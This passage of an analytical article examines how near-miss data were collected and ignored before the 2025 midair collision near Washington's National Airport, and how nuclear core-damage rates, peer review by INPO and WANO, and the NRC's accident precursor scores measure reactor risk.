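| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Per month | Rate |
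|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 62 operations |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 | 1 in 11,100 |

The NTSB gives the 85 events as 0.004% of operations, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009%.

The total of 15,214, which Homendy announced in March 2025, is a poor measure of danger because radar data don't show whether a helicopter crew was watching the airliner, and controllers at DCA routinely approved visual separation. The 85 events, all of which happened while the airliner was arriving, are more worrying. They occurred about once every two weeks, or once in about 5,600 landings if half of the operations were landings.

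### What one collision in 86 events suggests

Adding the collision to the 85 events gives one disaster in 86 events, a conditional probability of about 1.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 6.3%, a more than 200-fold range.

The estimate is uncertain, and it is probably too high because the events were counted only after a collision, over a period that ended just before it. The FAA first charted the helicopter routes in 1986 and had barely changed their layout since. If events this close had happened at the same rate throughout, there would have been about 1,000 of them, and one collision would mean a probability of 0.1% per event. The 85 events also took place all around the airport, so they may not represent the risk where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33.

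A regulator looking at the data at the end of 2024 would have seen 85 close events and no collisions. By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with a collision probability as high as 3.5% per event. One possible standard for acceptable risk is IATA's worldwide rate for 2021–25, one fatal accident of any kind per 5.6 million flights. DCA has about 145,000 commercial landings a year, so at that rate it would have a fatal accident every 39 years. In that time it would also have about 1,000 events as close as the 85. If one in 1,000 or more of them ended in a collision, helicopters alone would make flying into DCA riskier than the average flight worldwide is from all causes. To show from the collision record alone that the probability was lower than that, the FAA would have needed about 3,000 such events without a collision, which would have taken 115 years.

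A crude estimate from geometry would not have needed any collisions. The jet's wings spanned 76 feet and the helicopter's rotor 54 feet, so the two touch if their centres pass within about 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. Suppose that a helicopter is equally likely to pass anywhere in a window that reaches 1,500 feet to each side of the jet and 200 feet above and below it. The chance of a collision is then

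(130 × 40) / (3,000 × 400) ≈ 0.4%

or one collision every nine years at DCA's rate of 26 such events a year. The true chance should be lower, since pilots steer away from aircraft they can see and the route was meant to keep helicopters low. But it would have to be more than four times lower to meet the one-in-1,000 standard, and the protections that made it lower were eyesight and an altitude limit that half of the flights on that part of Route 4 exceeded.

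No one could have predicted a collision in 2025 from this, but it means the FAA had no good evidence that the risk was acceptable. The agency could have kept helicopters off that stretch of Route 4 while aircraft were using runway 33. This would have caused little disruption, because only about 7% of landings used that runway when traffic was arriving from the south.

### Who held the data

Each organization had part of the record. The table uses the NTSB's counts of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near DCA.

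| Record | Close calls | Period | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | 85 | 2020–24 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 | 2011–23 | FAA air traffic organization, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 | 2013–24 | FAA air traffic organization, ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA | 33 | 1988–2024 | Public |
| Radar tracks, within 500 feet | 348 | 2018–25 | FAA air traffic organization |
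| Army near-miss reports | 0 | 2019–25 | Army |

The 85 pilot reports match the 85 radar events only by coincidence, and several reports may describe the same event.

The FAA's air traffic organization, which employs the controllers, had the most data. Besides these records, it had an automated system that scans radar data for risky encounters and sends the worst to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the system sent them 874 encounters from the area around DCA, and they classed none as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers looked largely at whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter crew flying under approved visual separation may not have broken any. In 2022 the FAA also began a process for studying encounters in aggregate, but it paused the process after three months for revisions and still had no date for nationwide use when the NTSB finished its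 report.

A common safety measure counts TCAS orders to climb or descend, but TCAS gives none below 900 feet, so the measure missed the encounters nearest the runway at DCA. By this measure, DCA looked safer than average, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 airliner flights against 21.7 nationally. About half of the airliners using DCA also did not record the traffic warnings that TCAS gives before such an order.

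In fairness to the FAA, the reports were hard to pick out. The 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518 that controllers filed for DCA airspace, or about one in 1,900, and nobody had defined how close was too close. Even after the accident, the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, according to Price (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board.

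PSA had its own pilots' reports and summaries from ASIAS, but it could not see the radar counts. It had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at DCA.

Unlike US airlines, the Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so nobody in the Army knew how often crews exceeded the altitude limit on Route 4. Defense Department policy required such monitoring, but an Army official testified that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had declined to fund it. An earlier Army data programme had stalled during procurement. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

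Army pilots also had no easy way to learn about their own near misses. When a helicopter without TCAS sets off an alert in an airliner, the helicopter crew may never hear of it, and the FAA had no established process for telling them. This mattered because when one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off alerts at DCA, it changed its procedures.

### The advice to move Route 4

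Controllers in DCA's tower came closest to preventing the accident. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes an aeroplane coming within 200 feet of a helicopter and abandoning its landing. Controllers then formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the runway 33 approach and over a motorway.

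The route stayed where it was. One member recalled hearing that the FAA could not remove it because of security or the continuity of government. Others remembered repeating the proposal in later years. The NTSB could not obtain records of the requests or any replies.

In 2022 the group asked the FAA for a smaller change, marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where Route 4 met the runway 33 approach. The proposal also included new helicopter zone boundaries, drawn up in response to noise complaints. The FAA adopted the boundaries but rejected the hotspots, saying that the term applied to movement on the ground and that the chart's specification did not allow for them.

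### Collecting, analysing and acting

Collecting reports, analysing them and acting on them are separate jobs, and each failed in a different place. The Army collected almost no reports. The FAA's air traffic organization collected many but did not routinely aggregate them. The controllers in the working group analysed the risk and correctly identified its location, but they could not move a route, and the managers who could were not required to give them a reasoned answer.

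An FAA order required the agency's regional directors to review each helicopter chart every year, but the FAA could not produce records of these reviews for the Washington chart. The distance between Route 4 and the approach would have been an obvious thing to check in such a review.

Protecting people who report their own mistakes was not enough to fix this, and it is easier than protecting people who say that the schedule is unsafe. Controllers at DCA said they were comfortable filing voluntary reports, and they filed about 40 a year on all subjects. But some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. Homendy also cites managers' resistance to proposals from the tower to reduce arrivals.

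FAA officials described helicopter routes as recommended paths, never designed to keep helicopters and airliners apart. That is accurate, but it does not explain why the charts didn't warn pilots that the routes provided no such separation. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that the air traffic organization had missed the signs. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who oversees the FAA, had already conceded this in March 2025, when he told reporters that "the data was there", according to FlightGlobal.

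### Changes since the collision

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic around DCA immediately after the accident. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. An interim rule in January 2026 restricted the use of runway 33 while helicopters are nearby. The FAA has searched its data for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports, and it is replacing its separate safety management systems with a single one. Michigan Public's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025) reports that Duffy also promised to use AI to search the agency's data for hazards.

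The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026. Among other things, it asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell the operators involved. It asked the Army to monitor helicopter flight data. These measures would improve the collection and analysis of near-miss data. The NTSB also asked the FAA to design helicopter routes with vertical separation from runway approaches, a protection that would not depend on anyone noticing a trend. None of the 50 specifies how many close encounters would require the FAA to change a route.

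Congress has concentrated on equipment. Aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's positions and shows them to the pilots. An NTSB simulation found that a system using ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision instead of about 20. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the NTSB had recommended an ADS-B In requirement 17 times since 2006. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA told the NTSB that its existing requirements were adequate.

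In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require this equipment. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing costs and security, and in February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House, 264 to 133 (Fox 5 DC, *What is the ROTOR Act?*). In April the House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10, but victims' families objected that some of the technology it relied on was years from being widely available (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*).

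On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement to require ADS-B In, which Flight 5342 lacked, on airliners and other civilian aircraft. The provisions for military aircraft were still unsettled, according to Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, and Cruz said he believed Congress could pass the bill by the end of the year. The Army helicopter was not broadcasting through ADS-B Out on the night of the collision, but the NTSB concluded that this did not contribute to the crash, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet could not have received the broadcast.

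## Nuclear power: core damage per reactor-year

Nuclear plants have too few fatal accidents for analysts to measure their safety in deaths, as they do for airlines. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl killed two people at once, and radiation poisoning killed 28 more within three months. The association, which represents the industry, says that radiation from accidents at other commercial plants has killed no one. Japan's government, however, has recognised one Fukushima worker's fatal lung cancer as work-related, and attributes over 2,000 deaths to the strain of the evacuation. Nobody can identify which people got cancer from Chernobyl's fallout, so estimates of their number depend on disputed assumptions about the effects of low radiation doses.

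Engineers count core damage, meaning overheating that damages or melts a reactor's fuel, rather than deaths. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it melts if operators lose cooling for long enough. It also holds most of the plant's radioactive material, and little of that escapes until the fuel fails. The number of people harmed then depends on the walls around the reactor, the wind and how many people live nearby. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactivity. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable building. A count of deaths would leave out Three Mile Island, although its operators had lost control of the reactor.

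### How many accidents, and how often

By January 2026 the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, and 415 of them were operating, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Commercial plants have had three severe accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in 2011), or about one per 6,850 reactor-years.

With only three accidents, the underlying rate could be quite different from the observed one. If accidents occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a 95% interval for its average runs from 0.62 to 8.8. An average of 0.62 would produce three or more accidents only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.8 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 20,551 reactor-years by these averages gives a range from one accident per 33,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300.

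The number of core melts depends on the definition used. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four, because they add the 1967 melt at Chapelcross 2, a British power reactor near Dumfries. They leave out melts in military and experimental reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, count ten, including partial melts at early reactors and one at Greifswald, East Germany, in 1989. Both papers count Fukushima once, although three reactors melted there. The table applies each definition to the IAEA's 2026 total.

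| What counts | Events | Reactor-years per event | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 6,900 | 2,300 to 33,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 4,100 | 1,800 to 13,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting's list | 4 | 5,100 | 2,000 to 19,000 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list | 10 | 2,100 | 1,100 to 4,300 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 12 | 1,700 | 1,000 to 3,300 |

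Counting Fukushima as three events violates the Poisson assumption of independence because one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the intervals in those two rows are too narrow. Counting it once makes more sense for estimating how often accidents happen, though the estimate then leaves out that one accident can destroy several reactors.

There is a case for counting accidents at the early reactors. Rose and Sweeting exclude Enrico Fermi 1, near Detroit, and Lucens, in Switzerland, as experimental, but both are on the IAEA's list of power reactors, so the total operating time includes theirs. But some of the early melts damaged only a small part of the core, and nobody would now build most of those designs.

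At one accident per 6,850 reactor-years, today's fleet would have an accident about every 16 years, with an uncertainty interval of six to 80 years.

### Whether the rate fell

The three big accidents are too few to show whether the rate has changed. Rose and Sweeting's figures imply that reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 1986, a fifth of the present total, and two of the three accidents had happened by then. At a constant rate, at least two of the three would fall in that first fifth about 10% of the time. The longer list is much stronger evidence that the rate has fallen. Nine of its ten melts happened by the end of 1989, in the first quarter of total reactor-years, and the chance of that at a constant rate is about one in 30,000.

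Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reach the same conclusion with a regression that lets the rate change by a fixed proportion each year, as in the calendar formula. They find that the rate fell by 11% a year between 1955 and 2011, halving every six years. Their estimate for 2011 is one core melt per 31,000 reactor-years. If the rate were assumed constant, the estimate would be one per 1,500.

Fukushima also affects the two models' estimates very differently. Adding the accident raises the constant rate by 8%, but more than triples the 2011 rate in the model with a trend. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer a third model, because the same reactors run year after year and one year's risk is therefore related to the next. This model estimates the current rate from past years but gives older ones less weight, and Fukushima raises its estimate of the following year's risk tenfold. How much one accident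 changes the estimate therefore depends on how quickly the model discounts older years.

Other researchers have counted smaller accidents to get more data. *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (Hofert and Wüthrich, 2013) uses 61 accidents that cost over $20 million, from a database compiled by Benjamin Sovacool. Relative to the number of reactors operating, the accident rate was 0.36% per reactor-year from 1970 and 0.28% from 1988. An exponential fit to the period since 1970 gave a decline of 1.4% a year, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the true decline could easily be zero. The data from 1988 showed no decline.

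*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) enlarged the database to 174 events and fitted the same kind of trend from every starting year between 1970 and 2000. Only the trends that started before 1985 sloped clearly downwards. The paper concludes that the rate dropped around the time of Chernobyl and has stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% since, or about one such event a year worldwide.

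These counts could hide safety improvements during the flat period because the cost of each event includes lost electricity sales. An idle 1,000-megawatt reactor that normally sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million a day, so a three-week shutdown can reach the threshold without endangering anyone. If regulators became stricter about letting plants restart, the number of expensive events could hold steady while the plants grew safer. The databases also depend on what journalists and regulators made public. Rose and Sweeting found that the United States had 54 accidents on Sovacool's list, a rate per reactor-year over three times that of other countries, but they couldn't tell whether it had more accidents or reported them more fully.

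Of these researchers, only Rose and Sweeting test for learning directly, by relating the rate to cumulative reactor-years instead of calendar time. On Sovacool's list, the rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years. That is a 2.5-fold improvement over a little more than seven doublings of experience, or a learning rate of about 12%. But a shorter list from *The Guardian*, of events at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale, showed no learning, as the rate stayed at about one event per 1,000 reactor-years.

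Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the improvement came before about 1990. Since then, one core-damage accident has occurred in roughly 15,000 reactor-years. The 95% interval for the rate runs from one per 2,800 reactor-years to one per 600,000, so the rate may have kept falling steeply or stopped falling.

Severity adds another problem. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of an accident above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents became larger relative to the rest, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events. After 1980 the costs follow a Pareto distribution,

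P(cost > x) = (x / $20 million)^(−0.55)

so an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. With an exponent below 1 the average has no finite value, and the total depends mostly on the worst event so far. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. The sample of extreme accidents is tiny, and their forecasts have moved accordingly. The 2015 paper put a 50% chance on a loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, and Wheatley's *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), based on 216 events, changed that to 60 to 150 years. Still, if small accidents can become rarer while large ones do not, a falling count of small accidents is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

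### What plant risk models predict

Engineers also estimate the frequency of core damage without waiting for accidents. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. If a pipe breaks once in 100 years and each of two pumps independently fails to start one time in 100, the plant loses cooling once in a million years. If a flood or a maintenance error also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the predicted accident becomes about eleven times as frequent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the engineers included events that can disable several safeguards at once.

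The first study of core damage risk for US regulators, in 1975, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. A 1990 study of five American plants estimated an average of one per 11,000, and a 2008 industry report gave one per 50,000. The World Nuclear Association puts the best plants now operating at about one per million, and those likely to be built soon at almost one per ten million.

Experience does not clearly refute these models, although critics often say it does. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares three to five core-damage events over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years with the one that a rate of one per 10,000 would predict. The mismatch has shrunk since then. Over 20,551 reactor-years, that rate predicts two accidents, and three or more would happen about a third of the time. Even the 1975 estimate of one per 20,000 predicts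 one accident, with a 9% chance of three or more. That estimate was for American reactors, which have had one severe accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, an unremarkable result at that rate.

The models appear to be much less accurate for large releases of radioactivity. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) reports that, for a fleet of 400 reactors, past events imply a major accident every 25 years, while the risk models imply one every 2,500 years. If the models' rate of one per million reactor-years were right for the world's fleet, the chance of two large releases by now, Chernobyl and Fukushima, would be about one in 5,000. Even without Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the Western models did not describe, the chance of one large release would be about one in 50.

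One reason for the gap is scope. Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists defend these assessments by saying that most cover only normal operation or only faults that begin inside the plant. That defends the method, but a regulator who treats the result as the total risk will still underestimate it. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors together, so safeguards that seemed separate failed from a single cause. The models also describe a plant that people run roughly as intended, whereas at Chernobyl operators had disabled safety systems for a test.

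The record has the opposite defect, since it mixes plants of every age and design, many of them since closed or rebuilt. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque show one way to combine the two. Treat a model's estimate as if it were earlier experience of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, then add the *y* accidents that happened in *E* reactor-years:

rate = (a + y) / (b + E)

If the 1990 study is counted as one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, adding three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years gives a rate of one per 7,600. The result depends on how many reactor-years the study is counted as, and no formula can determine that number. Operating experience will not soon confirm the newest claims. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below one per million reactor-years would require three million reactor-years without core damage, or over 7,000 years of operation by today's fleet.

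Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, also think the models are weakest at estimating the overall level of risk. They supplement the models with estimates based on precursors, which US regulators have long scored.

### Unplanned shutdowns

Some faults are common enough to show a trend within a few years. Reactors automatically stop the nuclear reaction, which operators call a scram, when a measurement such as pressure or water level goes outside its limits. The industry counts unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, about a year's running at 80% availability. The average in the United States fell from roughly seven in 1980 to below one by the late 1990s. Even at 0.7 per reactor, a fleet of 100 has about 70 scrams a year, enough to estimate the average to within about 25%.

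Scrams matter to safety because after each one the plant must remove the remaining heat with equipment that may not work. Risk assessments count them among the events that can start an accident. If the chance of core damage after a scram stays the same, a tenfold fall in scrams cuts the risk of core damage from scrams tenfold, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a tsunami.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, examined whether the risk of unplanned outages at US plants changed after Three Mile Island. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a reactor still running after a given time will stop in the next short interval. Its general form is

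h(t) = h₀(t)·e^(βx)

Here t is the time since the reactor last started, h₀(t) is a baseline risk, and x describes the circumstances, for instance whether the reactor was running before or after the accident. If e^β were 0.8, the risk of an outage would be 20% lower at every point in the run. This form suits reactors because a plant that has just restarted is more likely to stop than one that has been running for a while, and a simple count of outages ignores that difference.

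One study found a significantly lower risk of unplanned outages after the accident. Every American plant experienced the aftermath at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Stricter rules, better training and engineers' greater familiarity with ageing designs all arrived in the same years. Utilities also had a strong financial motive to keep reactors running, and a manager can reduce automatic scrams by relaxing the settings that trigger them or by pressing operators not to stop the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now counts manual scrams together with automatic ones, which removes one way of manipulating the figure.

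Indicators of this kind lose their value as plants improve, because they can't show which plant is most likely to have the next accident when nearly all of them have top marks. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists no event at a commercial nuclear plant serious enough to count as an abnormal occurrence.

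### INPO and WANO

A near miss preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. Misleading readings led the operators to believe the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open there while the reactor was at 97% power, and the operators made the same mistake.

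The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Its staff collect event reports from every US plant, select those that other plants could learn from, and send out an account of the cause with recommendations. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators and maintenance crews at work and checking, among other things, whether the plant acted on earlier recommendations. The FAA had no equivalent check on the warnings about helicopters near Washington.

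INPO keeps each plant's grade confidential but shares it with the other chief executives at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore raises a plant's premiums, and its chief executive has to face colleagues who know that his plant endangers theirs.

Those colleagues have good reason to care, because an accident at one plant can harm the whole industry. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, whoever owned them, and Germany closed eight of its own. US law also makes each reactor's owner liable for over $100 million if damages from an accident at any plant exceed the first layer of insurance.

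INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning assessment to the company, and its top executives left in early 1988. In this case, INPO's peer pressure depended on a regulator that could close the plant.

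Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl, to do similar work internationally. Almost every operator of commercial reactors belongs to it, including those in Russia and China. But its members share no regulator or insurer, and a utility in one country has little influence over a utility in another. Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, was a member. WANO's reviews then focused more on how people ran the plant than on whether its sea wall was high enough. After the accident, WANO extended them to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design, and shortened the interval between reviews from six years to four. Wheatley and colleagues report that WANO's chairman has said the industry is overconfident about risk and often understates how severe accidents are.

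Both organizations keep their findings confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. This prevents outside researchers from comparing the grades with later accidents and scrams, so they can't measure how much of the improvement came from peer review.

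## How US regulators score nuclear near misses

The NRC scores each serious near miss at an American reactor by its conditional probability of core damage. The scoring is done by its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979 and pioneered the field, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004).

The programme grew out of a review of WASH-1400, the 1975 study of core damage risk. The NRC formed an independent review group, usually called the Lewis Committee, which recommended in 1978 that the agency use the study's methods to analyse real events as they occurred. The accident at Three Mile Island the following March made the job urgent. Sattison, who helped build the programme's risk models, thinks the timing was unfortunate because people then mainly wanted to know how close other events had come to core damage. As a result, the programme ranked events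 by severity and neglected how often each kind happened.

### From event report to score

US law requires nuclear plants to report any event that takes them outside the terms of their licence or that disables or degrades a safety function. NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and would notice a missing report, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". For airline crews, by contrast, reporting most errors is voluntary.

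According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory then compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, a coolant leak or the failure of a safety system. They can also flag any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They screen out about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest and can often dismiss one with a simple calculation based on pessimistic assumptions.

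For each remaining event, an analyst takes the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model of that plant, and changes it to match what happened. Whatever failed in the event also fails in the model. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, because it may have worked by luck. A second analyst checks the result, and the plant has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes it.

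The calculation depends on the kind of event. If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, the score is the extra probability of core damage that built up while it was broken:

increase = (f₁ − f₀) × T

where f₀ is the plant's normal frequency of core damage, f₁ the frequency with the fault, and T how long the fault lasted. Suppose that a broken diesel generator raises the frequency from 2 to 6 per 100,000 years. Three months in that state add 4 in 100,000 × 0.25, or one in 100,000. A fault that is half as dangerous but lasts twice as long gets the same score.

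An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). A score of at least one in 10,000 makes it an "important" precursor, and at least one in 1,000 a "significant" one. NRC inspectors score a plant's failings separately and use colours for the same scale. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, green means below one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000 and red anything higher. The precursor programme usually adopts the inspectors' result if that result covers everything that was out of service at the time.

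A shutdown or power loss counts as a precursor only if it scores at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) and at least as high as a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling would, so the threshold is higher at some plants. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that scored 6×10⁻⁶ and did not count, because the plant's threshold was 1.8×10⁻⁵. An event at South Texas Project four months later scored 4×10⁻⁶ and did count.

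### The South Texas fire

At 7:02 a.m. on 24 July 2024, a shunt reactor failed and caught fire in the switchyard at South Texas Project, a plant with two nuclear reactors. A shunt reactor is an electrical device that limits the voltage on long power lines, and this one held about 15,700 gallons of oil. Smoke containing ionised gas, which conducts electricity, reached the overhead lines of both circuits that linked Unit 1 to the grid and short-circuited them. Unit 1 lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency diesel generators started.

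Many of the pumps that cool a reactor after a shutdown run on electricity. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) reports that losing outside power can account for most of the risk from internal faults at some plants. The NRC sent a special inspection team to the South Texas plant in September 2024. According to NRC (2024), Unit 2 had shut down unexpectedly twice, including once in May, and safety equipment had behaved unexpectedly both times.

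To score the July event, analysts set the probability of losing outside power to 1, because it had happened, and removed every other way for an accident to start. They then used the model to work through the plant's defences. Auxiliary feedwater pumps send water to the steam generators, where it carries heat away from the reactor. If these pumps all fail, operators can inject water directly into the reactor and let it escape through relief valves, a last resort called feed-and-bleed. If that fails too, the core overheats.

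In the NRC inspectors' own calculation, reported in *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), this path accounts for about 85% of the total, or roughly 2 in a million. The event tree below shows the path. Its two failure probabilities are illustrative, chosen to multiply to that figure.

| Auxiliary feedwater | Feed-and-bleed | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
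| Works (0.9998) | Not needed | Core safe | 0.9998 |
| Fails (0.0002) | Works (0.99) | Core safe | 0.000198 |
| Fails (0.0002) | Fails (0.01) | Core damage | 0.000002 |

The precursor programme estimated 3.6×10⁻⁶ (rounded to 4×10⁻⁶) and the inspectors estimated 2.5×10⁻⁶. Both calculations used the NRC's model of the same plant, and the inspectors took their probability that operators would fail to restore outside power from the programme's calculation. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that the model is right, although the inspectors' analyst treated the similarity as a reason for high confidence.

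The analyst also tested how much the result depended on the data. Using the plant's own failure records for its diesel generators instead of industry figures cut the score to 9.88×10⁻⁷, just below the one-in-a-million threshold for a precursor. When the analyst ran the model 5,000 times with randomly varied inputs, about 70% of the results were above that threshold. These runs measure uncertainty about the inputs, but they cannot show whether a path to core damage is missing from the model.

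The inspectors' analysis of the July fire at Unit 1 may have omitted a failed relief valve. That October, the valve failed to open from the control room, a fault that *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (Hunter, 2025) scored at 3×10⁻⁶. The 2024 annual report treats the valve as out of service for a year, which would include the date of the fire, and feed-and-bleed depends on valves of this kind. The inspectors' list of changes to their model for the fire does not include a failed valve. The effect may be small, because in their model only one of two valves has to work, but the programme exists partly to catch overlapping faults.

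### Results for 2024 and the decade before it

Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection finding that had no event report. Six of the ten involved an emergency diesel generator or the fan that cools its room. The NRC counts precursors by reactor, so one faulty diesel at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania appears twice. The South Texas plant had three precursors in 2024 and only one in all the years before.

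Between 2015 and 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, were important precursors and account for about 65% of the decade's total precursor risk. On average, each of the two carried about as much risk as 67 of the others. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of how the risk is changing.

Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade in the overall rate of precursors or in their total risk. Of the groups he tested, only precursors at boiling-water reactors, one of the two American reactor types, fell significantly. Because he found no significant increases, he concludes that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective.

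That is more than the data can support. With about seven precursors a year, the rate would need to change by about 8% a year, enough to double or halve it over the decade, for the test to have an even chance of detecting the change. With only two important precursors, the test could hardly detect any change in the most serious events. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the record set in 1990–92. This trend is not statistically significant either, but plants rely on diesel generators when they lose outside power.

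The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out on 16 June 2026. The NRC's abnormal-occurrence report for fiscal 2025 had to include any significant precursor, and it listed no events at commercial plants.

### The earlier decline

The record before 2000 looks very different. The NRC lists every significant precursor since 1969 except Three Mile Island, which it leaves out because that accident ended in core damage. The table shows the sum of the listed precursors' scores.

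| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–79 | 41 | 1.0 | 0.4 (Browns Ferry, 1975) |
| 1980–89 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.01 (Davis-Besse, 1985) |
| 1990–99 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.006 (Shearon Harris, 1991) |
| 2000–24 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 (Davis-Besse, 2002) |

The sum of the scores is the expected number of core-damage accidents from these events. For 1969–79 it is about one, and none of the 41 events led to core damage. If the scores were right, the chance of no core-damage accidents was about 31%, so the outcome neither confirms nor contradicts them.

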